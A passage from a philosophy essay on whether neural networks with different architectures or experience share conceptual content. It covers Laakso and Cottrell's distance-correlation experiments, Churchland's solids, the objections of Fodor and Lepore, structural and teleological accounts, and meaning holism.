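In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. They used only the real encoding, now with all 61 readings for each sample, and a variation on the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that shared an encoding had a mean correlation of 0.934, whichever encoding it was. The hidden layers' mean correlation with the input patterns was only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so they were not just copying their inputs. Another ten networks for each encoding, with five hidden units and different starting weights, had mean correlations of 0.93 and 0.94.

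This is good evidence against one version of the worry about different brains. Networks with different weights and different numbers of units can have nearly the same distances between the same stimuli, at least if they have the same inputs and the same task. But the correlation between the real and the sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because the networks in this experiment had trained for less time. Training could stop after 500 passes if the error on held-out samples had not fallen for 50 passes. In the first experiment, each network trained for twice as many passes as it took to reach its lowest error, so one that did best at pass 2,500 continued to pass 5,000.

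The explanation is plausible. If both kinds of network had grouped each colour tightly, the correlation would probably have been well above 0.3, even if the two arrangements of groups were unrelated. So at least one kind probably learned the task while its colours were still spread out, and more training might have tightened them. But Laakso and Cottrell also changed other things, including the number of readings, the sequential code and the order of presentation. Networks that shared an encoding also reached a correlation of 0.934 with the same short training.

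Accepting the explanation also raises a problem. Both kinds of network had learned to sort the colours, so they largely agreed about which samples were red, but by Laakso and Cottrell's own criterion they represented the colours quite differently. Two creatures can then use the same categories without sharing contents, and whether they share contents may depend on how long each has practised something that both can already do. If longer training would have raised the figure mainly by tightening the groups, the increase would reflect the networks' existing agreement about categories, not a new agreement about how the colours relate to one another.

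Laakso and Cottrell cautiously concluded that individuals with different sense organs "may represent the world in similar ways". Their first experiment supports this, but neither experiment supports the stronger claim that such individuals usually will. This matters for Churchland, who had said in 1993 that creatures with no sense organs in common could have essentially the same concepts. The comparison between the real and sequential networks came closest to testing his claim, and it produced the lowest correlations in both experiments.

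The right answer may be 0.3. Someone who has never seen any paint could sort tins by stock number and put all the reds on one shelf, but we might hesitate to say that her concept of red is the same as the customer's. If 0.3 is right, it counts in favour of distance correlation, which detected a real difference that the sorting did not show, and the higher figure in the first experiment is the surprising one.

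Laakso and Cottrell published a longer account of their work in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2000. Townsend's University of Adelaide philosophy thesis, *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), summarises the 2000 experiments and reports repeating all of them with similar results. He describes the same two sets of networks, with correlations above 0.9 between networks that shared an encoding. Correlations between networks with different encodings were also significant, except when one of them used the sequential encoding. He attributes that exception to the sequential numbers being assigned to the colours rather than derived from the light.

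### Churchland's solids

Churchland used the result in "Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity" (1998), working from an unpublished manuscript by Laakso and Cottrell. Fodor and Lepore quote him as calling the result a "decisive answer" to their challenge. In his early colour and taste examples, a state's coordinates on labelled axes determined what it represented. By 1998, he held that only a state's position relative to the other points mattered.

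Churchland pictured these relative positions as a solid. Each corner is a category's prototype, which is the average of the points in that category's region, and straight lines join every pair of prototypes. In his example, which Townsend reproduces, two imaginary networks sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. The two solids differ in position and orientation within their spaces but have the same shape, so Churchland concluded that the networks have similar representations. He did not think the spaces needed a common reference point, since there would generally be only one way to fit one solid onto the other.

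Churchland also gave a formula for cases where the fit is imperfect. It divides the difference between each edge's lengths in the two networks by their sum, averages the results over all the edges, and subtracts that average from 1. For the four colours above, the result for every edge is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 1/3, so networks A and B have a similarity of 0.67, although their distance correlation is 1. The formula treats a difference in overall size as a difference in representation, which seems wrong if only shape matters. Townsend compared the two measures on his own networks, found that they can disagree, and preferred distance correlation. Churchland did not compare them, and relied on Laakso and Cottrell's figures for evidence.

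Churchland also meant the solids to allow comparisons between spaces of different dimension, such as one with 80 axes and one with a thousand. A solid with few corners needs only a few dimensions, however many axes the space has. Two points always lie on a line, three on a plane, and in general *n* points need at most *n* − 1 dimensions. The solid for the four families, for example, needs at most three. Churchland argued that if two spaces contain solids of the same shape, each must contain a flat region with just enough dimensions to hold its solid. These two regions have the same number of dimensions, so we can compare the solids directly. In the colour example, network B has three axes, but its rectangle lies entirely in the plane where the third unit equals 5, and we can lay A's rectangle on it after adjusting the size.

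Fodor and Lepore (1999) read this as the claim that my neural space is embedded in yours if my axes are a subset of yours, so that my possible brain states are also a subset of yours. They replied that nothing similar holds for concepts. Suppose my concept ROCK has a position on three axes, for hardness, colour and weight. You put ROCK in the same place on those axes, but you also have an axis for animacy, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our ROCK concepts agree on every axis we share, yet they don't seem very similar.

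This is a good argument against comparing only the shared axes, but comparing Churchland's solids doesn't require that. The flat region that holds a solid can have "some orientation or other", in the words Fodor and Lepore quote, so it need not line up with any axes. An unusual view about rocks would also change the solid. Suppose ROCK and TURTLE are 0.5 apart on the three shared axes. If you place rocks 0.6 higher than turtles on animacy, the distance in your space becomes √(0.25 + 0.36), or about 0.78. Enough differences like this would give your solid a different shape from mine, which would lower the distance correlation between them.

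This does not answer Fodor and Lepore's broader complaint. Churchland praised measures that are unaffected by differences in connections, sensory inputs and "neural dimensionality", but in their view such measures show only when two brains are in similar states, not whether those states share a content. Churchland can answer this complaint, like Calvo Garzon's warning, only by holding that the pattern of distances is the content.

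### All the points or only the prototypes

Churchland described solids made of prototypes, whereas Laakso and Cottrell's figures come from every stimulus. He thought that using every point would simply give a finer-grained measure of the same thing. Townsend tested this with networks that learned to identify people from photographs. One data set had ten people with eight photographs each, and the other, from Yale, had fifteen people with eleven each. For each pair of networks he calculated distance correlation in three ways: over all the photographs, over one prototype per person, and over the photographs of each person separately. The averages were:

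| Data set | Hidden units | All photographs | Prototypes | Within each person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten people | 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Fifteen people | 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Ten people | 5 to 25 | 0.83 | 0.07 | below 0.1 |
| Fifteen people | 5 to 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

With 80 hidden units, all three figures are fairly high. In the smaller networks, the overall figure would still suggest that they represent faces in much the same way, but the arrangements of their prototypes have almost nothing in common. Townsend's networks identified between 91% and 99% of the photographs he had held back, so the smaller ones were not failing at the task. They all grouped photographs of the same person together, but were alike in almost nothing else about how they related the faces. This is the grouping effect described earlier for the colour networks, but in networks that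 someone actually trained.

The small networks largely share contents by Laakso and Cottrell's standard but not by Churchland's, because the solids he describes would have quite different shapes. In his theory, a category's content depends on its position relative to the other categories, so the prototype figure is the more relevant one for him, but it was not reported for the original experiments.

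The colour results support Churchland more than the face results do. Townsend trained further networks to classify colour samples by hue, lightness or strength of colour. Networks with the same task developed consistent arrangements of prototypes that matched independent descriptions of how the colours are related. One likely reason for the difference is that colours have a natural order, so placing orange between red and yellow helps a network, while any arrangement of ten people will do if the only task is to tell them apart. Networks with different colour tasks developed different arrangements even though they received identical inputs. On Churchland's view, whether two systems represent a thing alike would then depend partly on what they need to do with it, so the vet and the dog-walker, who do different things with dogs, might represent them differently.

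Prototypes also help with an objection that Calvo Garzon raised in 2003. Distance correlation requires both networks to receive identical stimuli, but no two people learn what a dog is from the same dogs. Townsend replies that we can compare the prototypes of two networks that have no training example in common. He applied this to colour networks that had learned from different data sets with partly overlapping categories, and again found consistent arrangements. The method can therefore compare the vet and the dog-walker even though they have met different dogs, but it does not help with Guadalajara, because the comparison leaves out any category that only one of the two networks has learned.

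## Does the same geometry guarantee the same content?

Suppose two networks place the same stimuli at exactly the same distances from one another. Churchland's answer to the objection works only if the networks therefore represent the same things. Fodor and Lepore denied in 1999 that this follows, because they thought he had confused two kinds of space.

### Units and properties

A neural dimension measures how active one unit is, while a semantic dimension stands for a property. The axes of Churchland's box of faces are semantic. In another diagram in the same 1995 book, the axes are named after neurons, and a point far along one means only that the cell is firing strongly. Fodor and Lepore thought Churchland had answered only how brains with different numbers of neurons could be in similar states. They compared this to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which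 is a reasonable question but has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

Physicalism doesn't imply that corresponding states of different networks have the same content. Some physicalists hold that brain states of the same kind have the same content, but a state of an 80-unit layer and its counterpart in a thousand-unit layer are not the same kind of state. They correspond only under some scheme for pairing them. Churchland needed a separate argument that such counterparts share a content, and Fodor and Lepore could not find one in his work.

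Fodor and Lepore also thought the claim was false. One reason was the ROCK example, in which you have an axis for animacy that I lack. In case our concepts still seem similar, they add an axis for abstractness, on which you rank rocks with the natural numbers. Homer is a less fanciful case. He knew that water is wet and drinkable and that it freezes in winter. His concept matched ours on the axes he had, but ours belongs to a theory with many more. They call the conditions for sharing content "non-monotonic", meaning that two concepts can count as similar on one set of axes but not when more are added.

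Distance correlation can register an odd opinion about rocks, but Fodor and Lepore's other example is harder to answer. In it, a certain pattern of activity across *n* neurons has the function of making a creature run away. If those neurons are part of a larger brain and keep all their connections to one another, the same pattern can still occur. But it may no longer cause flight, because that depends on which other cells the neurons connect to. The *n* neurons may not even work together as a unit in the larger brain.

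Fodor and Lepore used this case to argue that Churchland couldn't match brain states across brains of different sizes, let alone contents. The case is also a problem for distance correlation, which compares two layers and ignores what the networks do with them. Two networks could have identical hidden layers, and so a correlation of 1, while their output weights turn the same pattern into "flee" in one and "approach" in the other. If what a system does with a state is part of what the state represents, these two networks differ in content. Churchland himself had proposed in 1993 to compare patterns by what they lead a creature to expect and do.

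### Which corner is red?

Another difficulty arises even without any change in size or use. In the four-colour rectangle, swapping red with orange and green with blue leaves every distance unchanged, as does swapping red with green and orange with blue. The distances therefore don't determine which corner is red.

An irregular shape helps to some extent. In the first colour table, the distances between red, orange and blue were 0.32, 1.13 and 1.10. Because these all differ, two such triangles can be matched in only one way. Human colour space is also irregular, which should rule out most swaps, and some methods for matching networks without labels depend on such irregularities. But three towns 32, 113 and 110 kilometres apart form a triangle of the same shape. A unique match therefore shows that a point has the same place in its own pattern as red has among the colours, but not that the point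 has anything to do with colour.

Laakso and Cottrell never faced this problem, because they knew which colour sample had produced each point. Churchland's 1998 criterion also identifies the parts of a pattern by their causes. As Calvo Garzon quotes it, two networks have the same conceptual organisation if and only if some combination of shifts, rotations and reflections makes their patterns coincide, with the parts paired "as identified by what sensory inputs activate them".

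Churchland could say that causes only help an experimenter find which points correspond, and that geometry alone determines what the points represent. But then a network that enters a certain state in response to red would share all its contents with a swapped network that enters the corresponding state in response to orange. It seems better to admit that causes help to fix content, and Calvo Garzon reports that Churchland did accept some external constraints. The theory then combines causes and geometry, which brings back Fodor and Lepore's question of why causes alone shouldn't fix content.

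Calvo Garzon thought that even the mixture didn't settle a network's contents. He started from Quine's thought experiment, in which a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*, since nobody sees one without the other. Calvo Garzon's own variant was *99% of a rabbit, still attached to the rest*. He imagined three networks that read sentences one word at a time, so that each sentence traces a path through the hidden layer. The first learns the unknown language, the second learns English sentences about white rabbits and white cats, and the third learns sentences about white 99% parts of rabbits and cats. He predicted that the second and third would match the first equally well, because "white" combines with the animal words in a uniform way in all three. Causes can't distinguish the two interpretations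 either, since every scene that contains a rabbit also contains 99% of one.

Churchland replied privately that the third network's paths would have extra "kinks" and "elbows" from the vocabulary of fractions and parts. Calvo Garzon answered that the second network would have this vocabulary too, once it had learned all of English. For Calvo Garzon's example sentences, Churchland seems to be right, because "There is a white rabbit" takes five steps and the version with 99% parts takes eight. The argument is stronger if a single invented word replaces "rabbit" throughout. The two networks then receive the same patterns of words and should develop the same geometry, differing only in how we read the word. Calvo Garzon concluded, with Quine, that there is no fact about which of the two meanings the word has. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact needs to explain it by something besides geometry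 and causes.

### Same concept, different education

Two people can also share a concept even though their geometries differ. This is the problem of collateral information, and Calvo Garzon pointed out that Laakso and Cottrell's experiments did not address it. He reports that they and Churchland agreed, and that Cottrell said the experiments were never meant to address it. Their networks received the same colours in different encodings, so the experiments were like a comparison of people with different eyes but the same experiences.

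Calvo Garzon proposed comparing different lives by training networks on different examples of the same thing. In his example, a network learns to add two numbers, each from 0.0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which allows 36 pairs. Five pairs are enough to teach it the rule if their sums are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, a training regime he calls inductively robust. Another network might see fourteen pairs, twelve of them with sums between 0.2 and 0.4. This regime is inductively weak because the network needs many more examples to learn the same rule.

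Calvo Garzon expected the hidden layers of two networks to be highly correlated if both had robust training regimes, even different ones, but weakly correlated if one regime was robust and the other weak. A dog breeder is like the robustly trained network and someone who has met a few dogs is like the weakly trained one, yet both people can tell dogs from everything else. If he is right, they share a public concept of dogs but not a geometry. He published the argument again in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003).

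This was a prediction, not an experimental result, and the addition network doesn't support it very well. Such a network can add the two inputs in its first hidden unit and leave the second at zero. It can also copy one input into each hidden unit and add them at the output. Both versions get all 36 sums right. But the pairs (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) produce the same point in the first version and points 0.71 apart in the second. Two networks could therefore differ in this way after identical training, so a low correlation wouldn't show that different experience had caused it.

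Townsend came closest to running the test, with colour networks trained on overlapping collections of samples. One collection had 627 samples in five hues, and the other had 1,269 in ten hues, including those 627. On the shared samples, the arrangements of the networks' prototypes correlated at 0.90 for networks trained on hue and 0.97 for networks trained on lightness or strength of colour. This is encouraging for Churchland, but both collections cover the range of colours evenly, so both regimes are robust in Calvo Garzon's sense, like the experience of two breeders, one of whom has worked with more breeds.

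Churchland could also accept a low correlation. According to Calvo Garzon, he allowed in 1998 that a matching geometry might be sufficient for a shared concept but not necessary. His example was Newton, who conceived of light as a stream of particles, and Huygens, who conceived of it as a train of waves. If so, the breeder and the casual acquaintance could share a concept for some other reason, but the theory would then need an account of that reason.

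### Causes, and the problem of error

The simplest candidate is the causal account Fodor favoured, on which DOG represents dogs because dogs cause it. The best argument for it is that it solves both problems just described. It settles which corner represents red, and it lets the vet and the dog-walker share a concept, whatever else they believe about dogs, so long as dogs produce the relevant state in both.

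Its main difficulty is the disjunction problem, which Fodor himself made famous. Suppose a fox at dusk sometimes makes me think DOG. If a state represents whatever causes it, my state represents dogs or foxes-at-dusk, so I was right about the fox. On this theory, mistakes are impossible. Townsend's networks for the strength of colours, for example, misclassified about 19% of the samples he had held back from the smaller collection. On the crude causal account, none of their hidden states was in error, because each represented exactly the samples that produced it.

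Fodor answered that the wrong causes depend on the right ones. Foxes cause DOG only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause DOG if foxes did not. Critics have found it hard to explain why the dependence runs in that direction without assuming that DOG already means dog.

A statistical answer is to let the most strongly associated cause win. Townsend discusses a version from 2016 by Azhar, who divides a hidden layer's space into the regions that the output weights treat alike. He then gives each region the content of the input class that contributes most to its mutual information, which is a measure of how much one variable tells us about another. The contribution of class *x* to region *y* is

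*p*(*x*, *y*) × log₂[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))]

Suppose a network sees five dogs and five foxes, and all five dogs and one fox land in the same region. Dogs contribute 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / (0.5 × 0.6)), or about 0.37, to that region. Foxes contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / (0.5 × 0.6)), or about −0.16. So the region represents dogs, and the fox counts as an error. This method works for a reliable classifier but not for a state that is usually wrong. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle presumably represents danger, even though most rustles are only wind.

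### Resemblance to the world

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, philosophers at Adelaide who supervised Townsend's thesis, keep Churchland's geometry but compare it with the thing represented instead of with another network. In papers of 2004 and 2006, they call this relation second-order resemblance. We can pair at least some of a network's states with things in the world so that, whenever a certain relation holds between two of the states, a corresponding relation holds between the two things, even though the states don't look like colours or faces. Lines on a weather map work this way. They lie close together where air pressure changes steeply, although distance on paper is nothing like pressure. Churchland took a similar position in *Plato's Camera* (2012), where he treats a network's activation space as a map of some domain and the current activation as a marker of the current location on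 it.

The best argument for this account is that it explains both success and error. A map helps its user because its layout matches the territory's, and it misleads where the two differ. The account also gives geometry an explanatory role that causes alone don't obviously fill.

Townsend tested the idea on his 660 colour networks. For each network, he correlated the distances between its prototypes with the distances between the same categories in the Munsell atlas, which arranges hues around a circle and lightness and strength along straight lines. The table gives the average correlations, and the averages from comparing the prototypes of networks with the same task.

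| Task | Samples | Network with network | Network with atlas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hues | 627 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 8 levels of lightness | 627 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 7 strengths | 627 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 10 hues | 1,269 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 8 levels of lightness | 1,269 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 7 strengths | 1,269 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The training specified each sample's category but not how the categories were related. Networks given the same samples but different tasks had much lower correlations, from 0.07 to 0.57 over all the samples. Townsend concluded that the networks form structures that fit their tasks, as structural accounts predict.

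The figures are weaker evidence that resemblance fixes content. Part of the arrangement was probably there before training, since averaging the raw light readings by category gives prototypes that already correlate at 0.76 to 0.88 with those in the hidden layer. The labelling problem also arises here. Five hues spaced evenly around a circle form a regular pentagon, and ten of the 120 ways of naming its corners give exactly the same distances. For lightness, reversing the scale so that the darkest samples are called the lightest gives distances that correlate at 0.98 with the originals. Agreement with the atlas therefore doesn't show whether a network represents lightness or darkness. Townsend, like Laakso and Cottrell, knew which was which because he knew what input each network had received.

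The main difficulty for structural accounts is that structural resemblances are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to be related to one another in the same way as some asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids, so a structural account needs a way to distinguish the right resemblance from the countless accidental ones. Most structural theorists say the system must use the resemblance, and that this use must explain why the system succeeds at what it does.

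### Clusters and what they are for

As Townsend describes it, Nicholas Shea's 2007 proposal assigns content to whole clusters of activation points, not to single points. Shea argues that clusters explain how a network handles a new input, whose activations may be unlike any from training. The new activations fall in an existing cluster, and the network treats the input as it treated earlier inputs in that cluster. What a cluster represents depends on the outputs it leads to when the network is right, not on its position relative to other clusters.

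This directly answers Fodor and Lepore. Two networks can share one cluster and no others, so you and I can share a concept of Nebraska even though only you have a concept of Guadalajara. But most of the geometry then no longer matters to content, which is a major drawback for anyone who wanted state-space semantics.

Townsend objects that Shea's account leaves out the fact that the colour networks' clusters take up similar arrangements every time. He also found order within clusters. Distances between samples of the same category had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.81 across networks with the same task, so the networks weren't treating all reds alike. Clusters can also be hard to define. Training tends to push points to the corners and edges of the space, and neighbouring clusters don't always have a clear gap between them.

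But Shea could accept all of these measurements, since he denied only that the arrangement of the clusters fixes what they represent. Townsend himself points out that the colour networks make no explicit use of the relations between and within categories. They only have to put each sample in the right category. If content requires use, then the network doesn't represent the order within a cluster, even though somebody could extract it. A correlation between two patterns can't show whether anything uses them.

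Shea's 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, emphasizes how a system uses a resemblance. As Williams explains it, the resemblance has to pass two tests. First, later processing must respond to the internal relation. Slight colour differences between neurons may happen to mirror something in the world, but they fail this test because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Rat place cells are Shea's standard example. Each is most active at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together. Several models suggest that the rat plans routes while standing still by running through these links between cells, which would work only because the links mirror the layout of the space.

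A system can succeed only if there is something it is supposed to do. For Shea, what it is supposed to do depends on whatever stabilised the behaviour in the past, such as natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the creature's survival. This also gives an answer to the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that flies past, but the habit persisted because enough of those things were nutritious flies. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore made a mistake, even if pellets trigger the same state as reliably as flies do.

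### What learning selects for

Training also shapes and preserves dispositions, so a similar account could apply to artificial networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use it to ask whether the vectors inside a language model can be about the world without human interpreters. A thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020) suggests that they cannot. An octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It has never come across a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it.

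Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning depends on why training kept an internal state. If training kept the state because the state tracked some condition in the world, and the state then influences what the model writes, the output has a meaning of its own. They argue that this can happen in two ways. Developers often adjust a trained model to fit people's preferences, including preferences for factual answers. In limited domains, learning to predict text can also be enough, because a task about the world may be hidden in the text. On this view, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such models understand anything.

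Williams agrees about the first route but is more cautious about the second. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model trained only to predict text still succeeds when it completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because people keep writing that. The same completion is a failure for a model that was also rewarded in training for true answers. The two models could have exactly the same geometry in every layer, but their states would have different standards of success and so might differ in content.

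It isn't clear, however, that preference training rewards truth. Raters reward answers that seem true to them, so training favours a false answer that seems true over a true one that doesn't. The disjunction problem therefore returns, because the history of rewards fits "is true" and "looks true to the raters" almost equally well. Appealing to history also has an odd consequence for shared contents. If someone accidentally assembled an exact copy of a trained network, the copy would have no history of selection, so on this account its states would represent nothing.

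Williams surveys experiments on how far language models use the resemblances inside them. Most of the experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and they used models that are weak by today's standards. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the activations for colour words in three models had a modest but statistically significant similarity to a standard space of perceived colours. This similarity could be a by-product of how people write about colours. They write about turquoise and navy in similar ways, so a model that mirrored only the statistics of colour words would also mirror the colours to some extent.

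Interventions on a model's activations are more informative. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that some models answer questions about capital cities by adding a particular vector partway through. When they added the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" while the model was processing China, this pushed the model towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, it was evidence that later processing responds to a relation between vectors. Chen and colleagues (2023) found directions in two models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Moving a city's activation away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country.

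This still doesn't show that the models use a map of the world rather than a map of how people write about it. Williams proposes adjusting a layer's geometry first towards the real relations and then towards the statistics of the text, to see which improves the model's performance more. The relations and the statistics differ in places, since writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Chen and colleagues altered only the match with real geography, and they scored the answers for truth, although their models had learned only to predict text.

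## Would similar content be enough without identical content?

Suppose we had an agreed way to measure how similar any two people's concepts of dogs or Nebraska are. This would help Churchland only if similar content can replace identical content in the explanations that normally rely on identical content. Fodor and Lepore argue in the first half of their 1999 article that it can't.

Holists have a strong reason to hope that similar content is enough. The "instability objection" is that, if holism is true, no two people ever mean the same thing. Besides the trouble this makes for psychological laws and changes of mind, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes further consequences. Two people could never disagree, because if one accepts "Dogs make good pets" and the other rejects it, they mean different things by it. Nobody could validly draw a new conclusion,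 since accepting it would change what the words in the premises meant. Communication would succeed only between people who already agreed about everything and had nothing to tell each other.

The objection assumes that every change in a word's relations changes its meaning. A holist could instead hold that many different patterns of relations determine the same meaning, but would then have to explain which differences don't count. The more common reply is that people never mean exactly the same thing but usually mean nearly the same thing. The encyclopedia lists Churchland, Harman, Block, Brandom, Pollock and Dresner among the defenders of this reply.

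### Nixon in a coma

Fodor and Lepore think a theory of meaning should state when sentences are true, explain how the meanings of words combine, account for what good translations preserve, and support explanations of what people do. They think a theory that failed at all four wouldn't be worth having.

Fodor and Lepore's example for truth is "Nixon is dead". An ordinary theory pairs "Nixon" with a certain man and "is dead" with the property of being dead, so the sentence is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Fodor and Lepore guess that a similarity theory would pair "is dead" with a range of properties that resemble being dead. These presumably include being comatose on one's deathbed, but Nixon would still be alive if he were comatose. Unlike expressions with the same meaning, expressions with similar meanings usually don't apply to the same things.

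A defender might loosen truth as well, so that "Nixon is dead" is roughly true if and only if Nixon's condition is similar to being dead. Fodor and Lepore answer that dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. They also doubt that anyone could explain what it is for two expressions to apply to similar sets of things. Overlap can't measure this similarity, because male college seniors are more like female college seniors than like rocks, but the set of male seniors shares no members with either of the other two sets.

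The argument assumes that a similarity theorist has to treat a word's meaning as inexact within one person's language. But Churchland was comparing different people, so he could hold that my word "dead" applies to exactly the dead and that yours applies to very nearly the same things. Something would still have to give my word its exact application, though, and a place near "comatose" in a space of concepts doesn't do that.

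### Cats, leopards and explosions

People understand sentences they have never encountered. The usual explanation is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. This requires "brown" to mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat". Fodor and Lepore express this requirement as the rule that whatever is part of a word's meaning is part of the meaning of any phrase that contains the word. They think the rule becomes false if we replace "is part of" with "is similar to part of".

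To show this, they link three items by resemblance. The meaning of "cat" resembles something in the sentence "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. That sentence has something in common with "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions can both hurt people. But "cat" isn't similar to anything in the explosion sentence.

The altered rule concerns phrases and the words inside them, so this example doesn't contradict it, because neither sentence contains the other. The altered rule follows from the original one. If "cat" resembles part of the meaning of "leopard", and that part carries over unchanged into the sentence about the mat, then "cat" resembles part of the sentence's meaning too. But the example does show that a chain of similarities can end far from where it began. This would be a problem if a word's meaning inside a sentence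 were only similar to its meaning elsewhere.

A similarity theorist can avoid the problem by requiring identical content only within each person. My "brown" makes the same contribution to every phrase I use, and your "brown" makes a similar contribution to yours. Suppose the vector for a phrase is the sum of the vectors for its words, and our two spaces are aligned. If your "brown" and "dog" are each 0.1 from mine, our vectors for "brown dog" are at most 0.2 apart. Similar words then make similar phrases, although the possible difference grows with the length of the phrase. Other ways of combining words can turn small differences into large ones. If we differ by a centimetre over where "tall" begins, "nobody in this room is tall" can be true in your language and false in mine.

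Holists face another compositionality problem even within one person's language. We can usually infer "it weighs less than three ounces" from "it's a pet fish", but not from "it's a pet" or "it's a fish" alone. So if meaning is a pattern of inferences, the meaning of the phrase doesn't seem to come from the meanings of its parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Block replied that a holist can count "if it's a fish, it weighs less than three ounces" among the inferences for "pet". Ruling that inference out would already assume that holism is false.

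Fodor and Lepore think the previous objection also applies to translation, even though translation looks easier for a similarity theory because translators rarely expect exact equivalents. They argue that a language has infinitely many sentences but a theory of translation must be finite, so the theory has to list pairs of words, such as "chat" and "cat", and give rules for building up to whole sentences. This works only if both languages are compositional. By the same reasoning, a similarity theorist who can explain composition has also answered the objection about translation.

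### Diamonds and zircons

The fourth job is to explain action. If you want something, believe that you won't get it unless you do a certain thing, and believe that you can do that thing, then other things being equal you will try to do it. This holds only if your belief is about the same thing you want. Fodor and Lepore's example is zircons, which manufacturers make to resemble diamonds. If Marilyn Monroe wants a diamond, the similarity gives us no reason to expect her to settle for a zircon. Likewise, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without, and telling such situations apart is a large part of what minds are for.

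All four objections rest on the same principle. Identical things are identical without qualification, but similar things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter which. Fodor and Lepore add that explanations must support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If two terms stand for the same property, they would apply to the same things in any circumstances, but something could have one of two similar properties without having the other.

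These examples all swap one concept for another within a single mind, which no similarity theorist has to allow. Monroe's concept of a diamond can stay the same and be quite distinct from her concept of a zircon. The harder question is whether one psychological law can cover both Monroe and a geologist, who think differently about diamonds. Both will probably go to a jeweller if they want a diamond, so similar concepts seem good enough here. But a third buyer might share almost all of Monroe's beliefs about diamonds, except that she thinks zircons are a kind of diamond. Her concept could be closer overall to Monroe's than the geologist's is, yet she would happily buy a zircon. A single measure of distance between concepts doesn't show which differences will affect what someone does.

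### Could a theory of meaning drop some of these jobs?

Fodor and Lepore guessed that none of this would persuade Churchland, and expected him to reply that he was giving up the traditional list of problems along with identity of content. They found that reply unconvincing because he would be offering to solve new problems that nobody could yet name, which sounded to them like "a pig in a poke". They also said that he sometimes seemed unable to decide whether he believed in similar meanings or doubted that there were meanings at all.

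Churchland had a better reason than his critics allowed for revising the list of four jobs that content is supposed to do. He wanted a theory of cognition that covered animals without language, and such a theory has no use for translation and little for the truth of sentences. But it still has to explain why an animal runs from one thing and eats another, so explaining action was the job he most needed to keep.

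Other holists still want content to do these jobs, so they add something to similarity. Some divide meaning into what a word applies to, which people can share exactly, and the word's role in a person's thinking, which can vary. Your sentence about dogs and mine then have the same truth conditions whatever else we believe. This deals with the Nixon case, but it relies on identity for the first part of meaning. Fodor and Lepore also asked what holds the two parts together, and why a word with the same role as "water" couldn't refer to the number four.

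Another addition is context. In Akeel Bilgrami's version, only some of a person's beliefs are active in any one conversation. If you offer me sugar for my coffee, what matters is that sugar is sweet and roughly what it looks like, and we probably agree on that even if one of us is a chemist. The context therefore specifies the respect in which two concepts have to match, which Fodor and Lepore's principle requires. This works less well when one person is telling the other something new, because the new information is relevant but not yet shared.

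A similarity theory also has to explain what two people with similar concepts have in common. A strict holist can't say that they share most of their beliefs, such as that cats make good pets, because on this view two people share that belief only if they mean the same by "pet", and they never do. One alternative is to compare the perceptual representations connected to each person's concepts, which needn't presuppose shared concepts. Dresner (2019), in *Holism, Meaning Similarity and Inferential Space*, instead offers an algebraic theory of similarity between patterns of inference. Neither approach helps much when two people's beliefs really differ. The encyclopedia's example is the concept of Omaha held by someone who grew up there and by someone who has never visited.

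### Adding Hemingway to Stein

How unstable a holistic system is in practice is partly an empirical matter. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, studied it with models that represent each word by the words that occur near it in a collection of texts, or corpus. In the simplest kind, a word's vector is a list of counts. They give an invented example:

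| | paws | bark | wing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

The usual measure of closeness here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, we multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. For dog and cat this gives 2,714 / (91.9 × 48.2), or about 0.61. The similarity is 0.21 for dog and bird and 0.06 for cat and bird.

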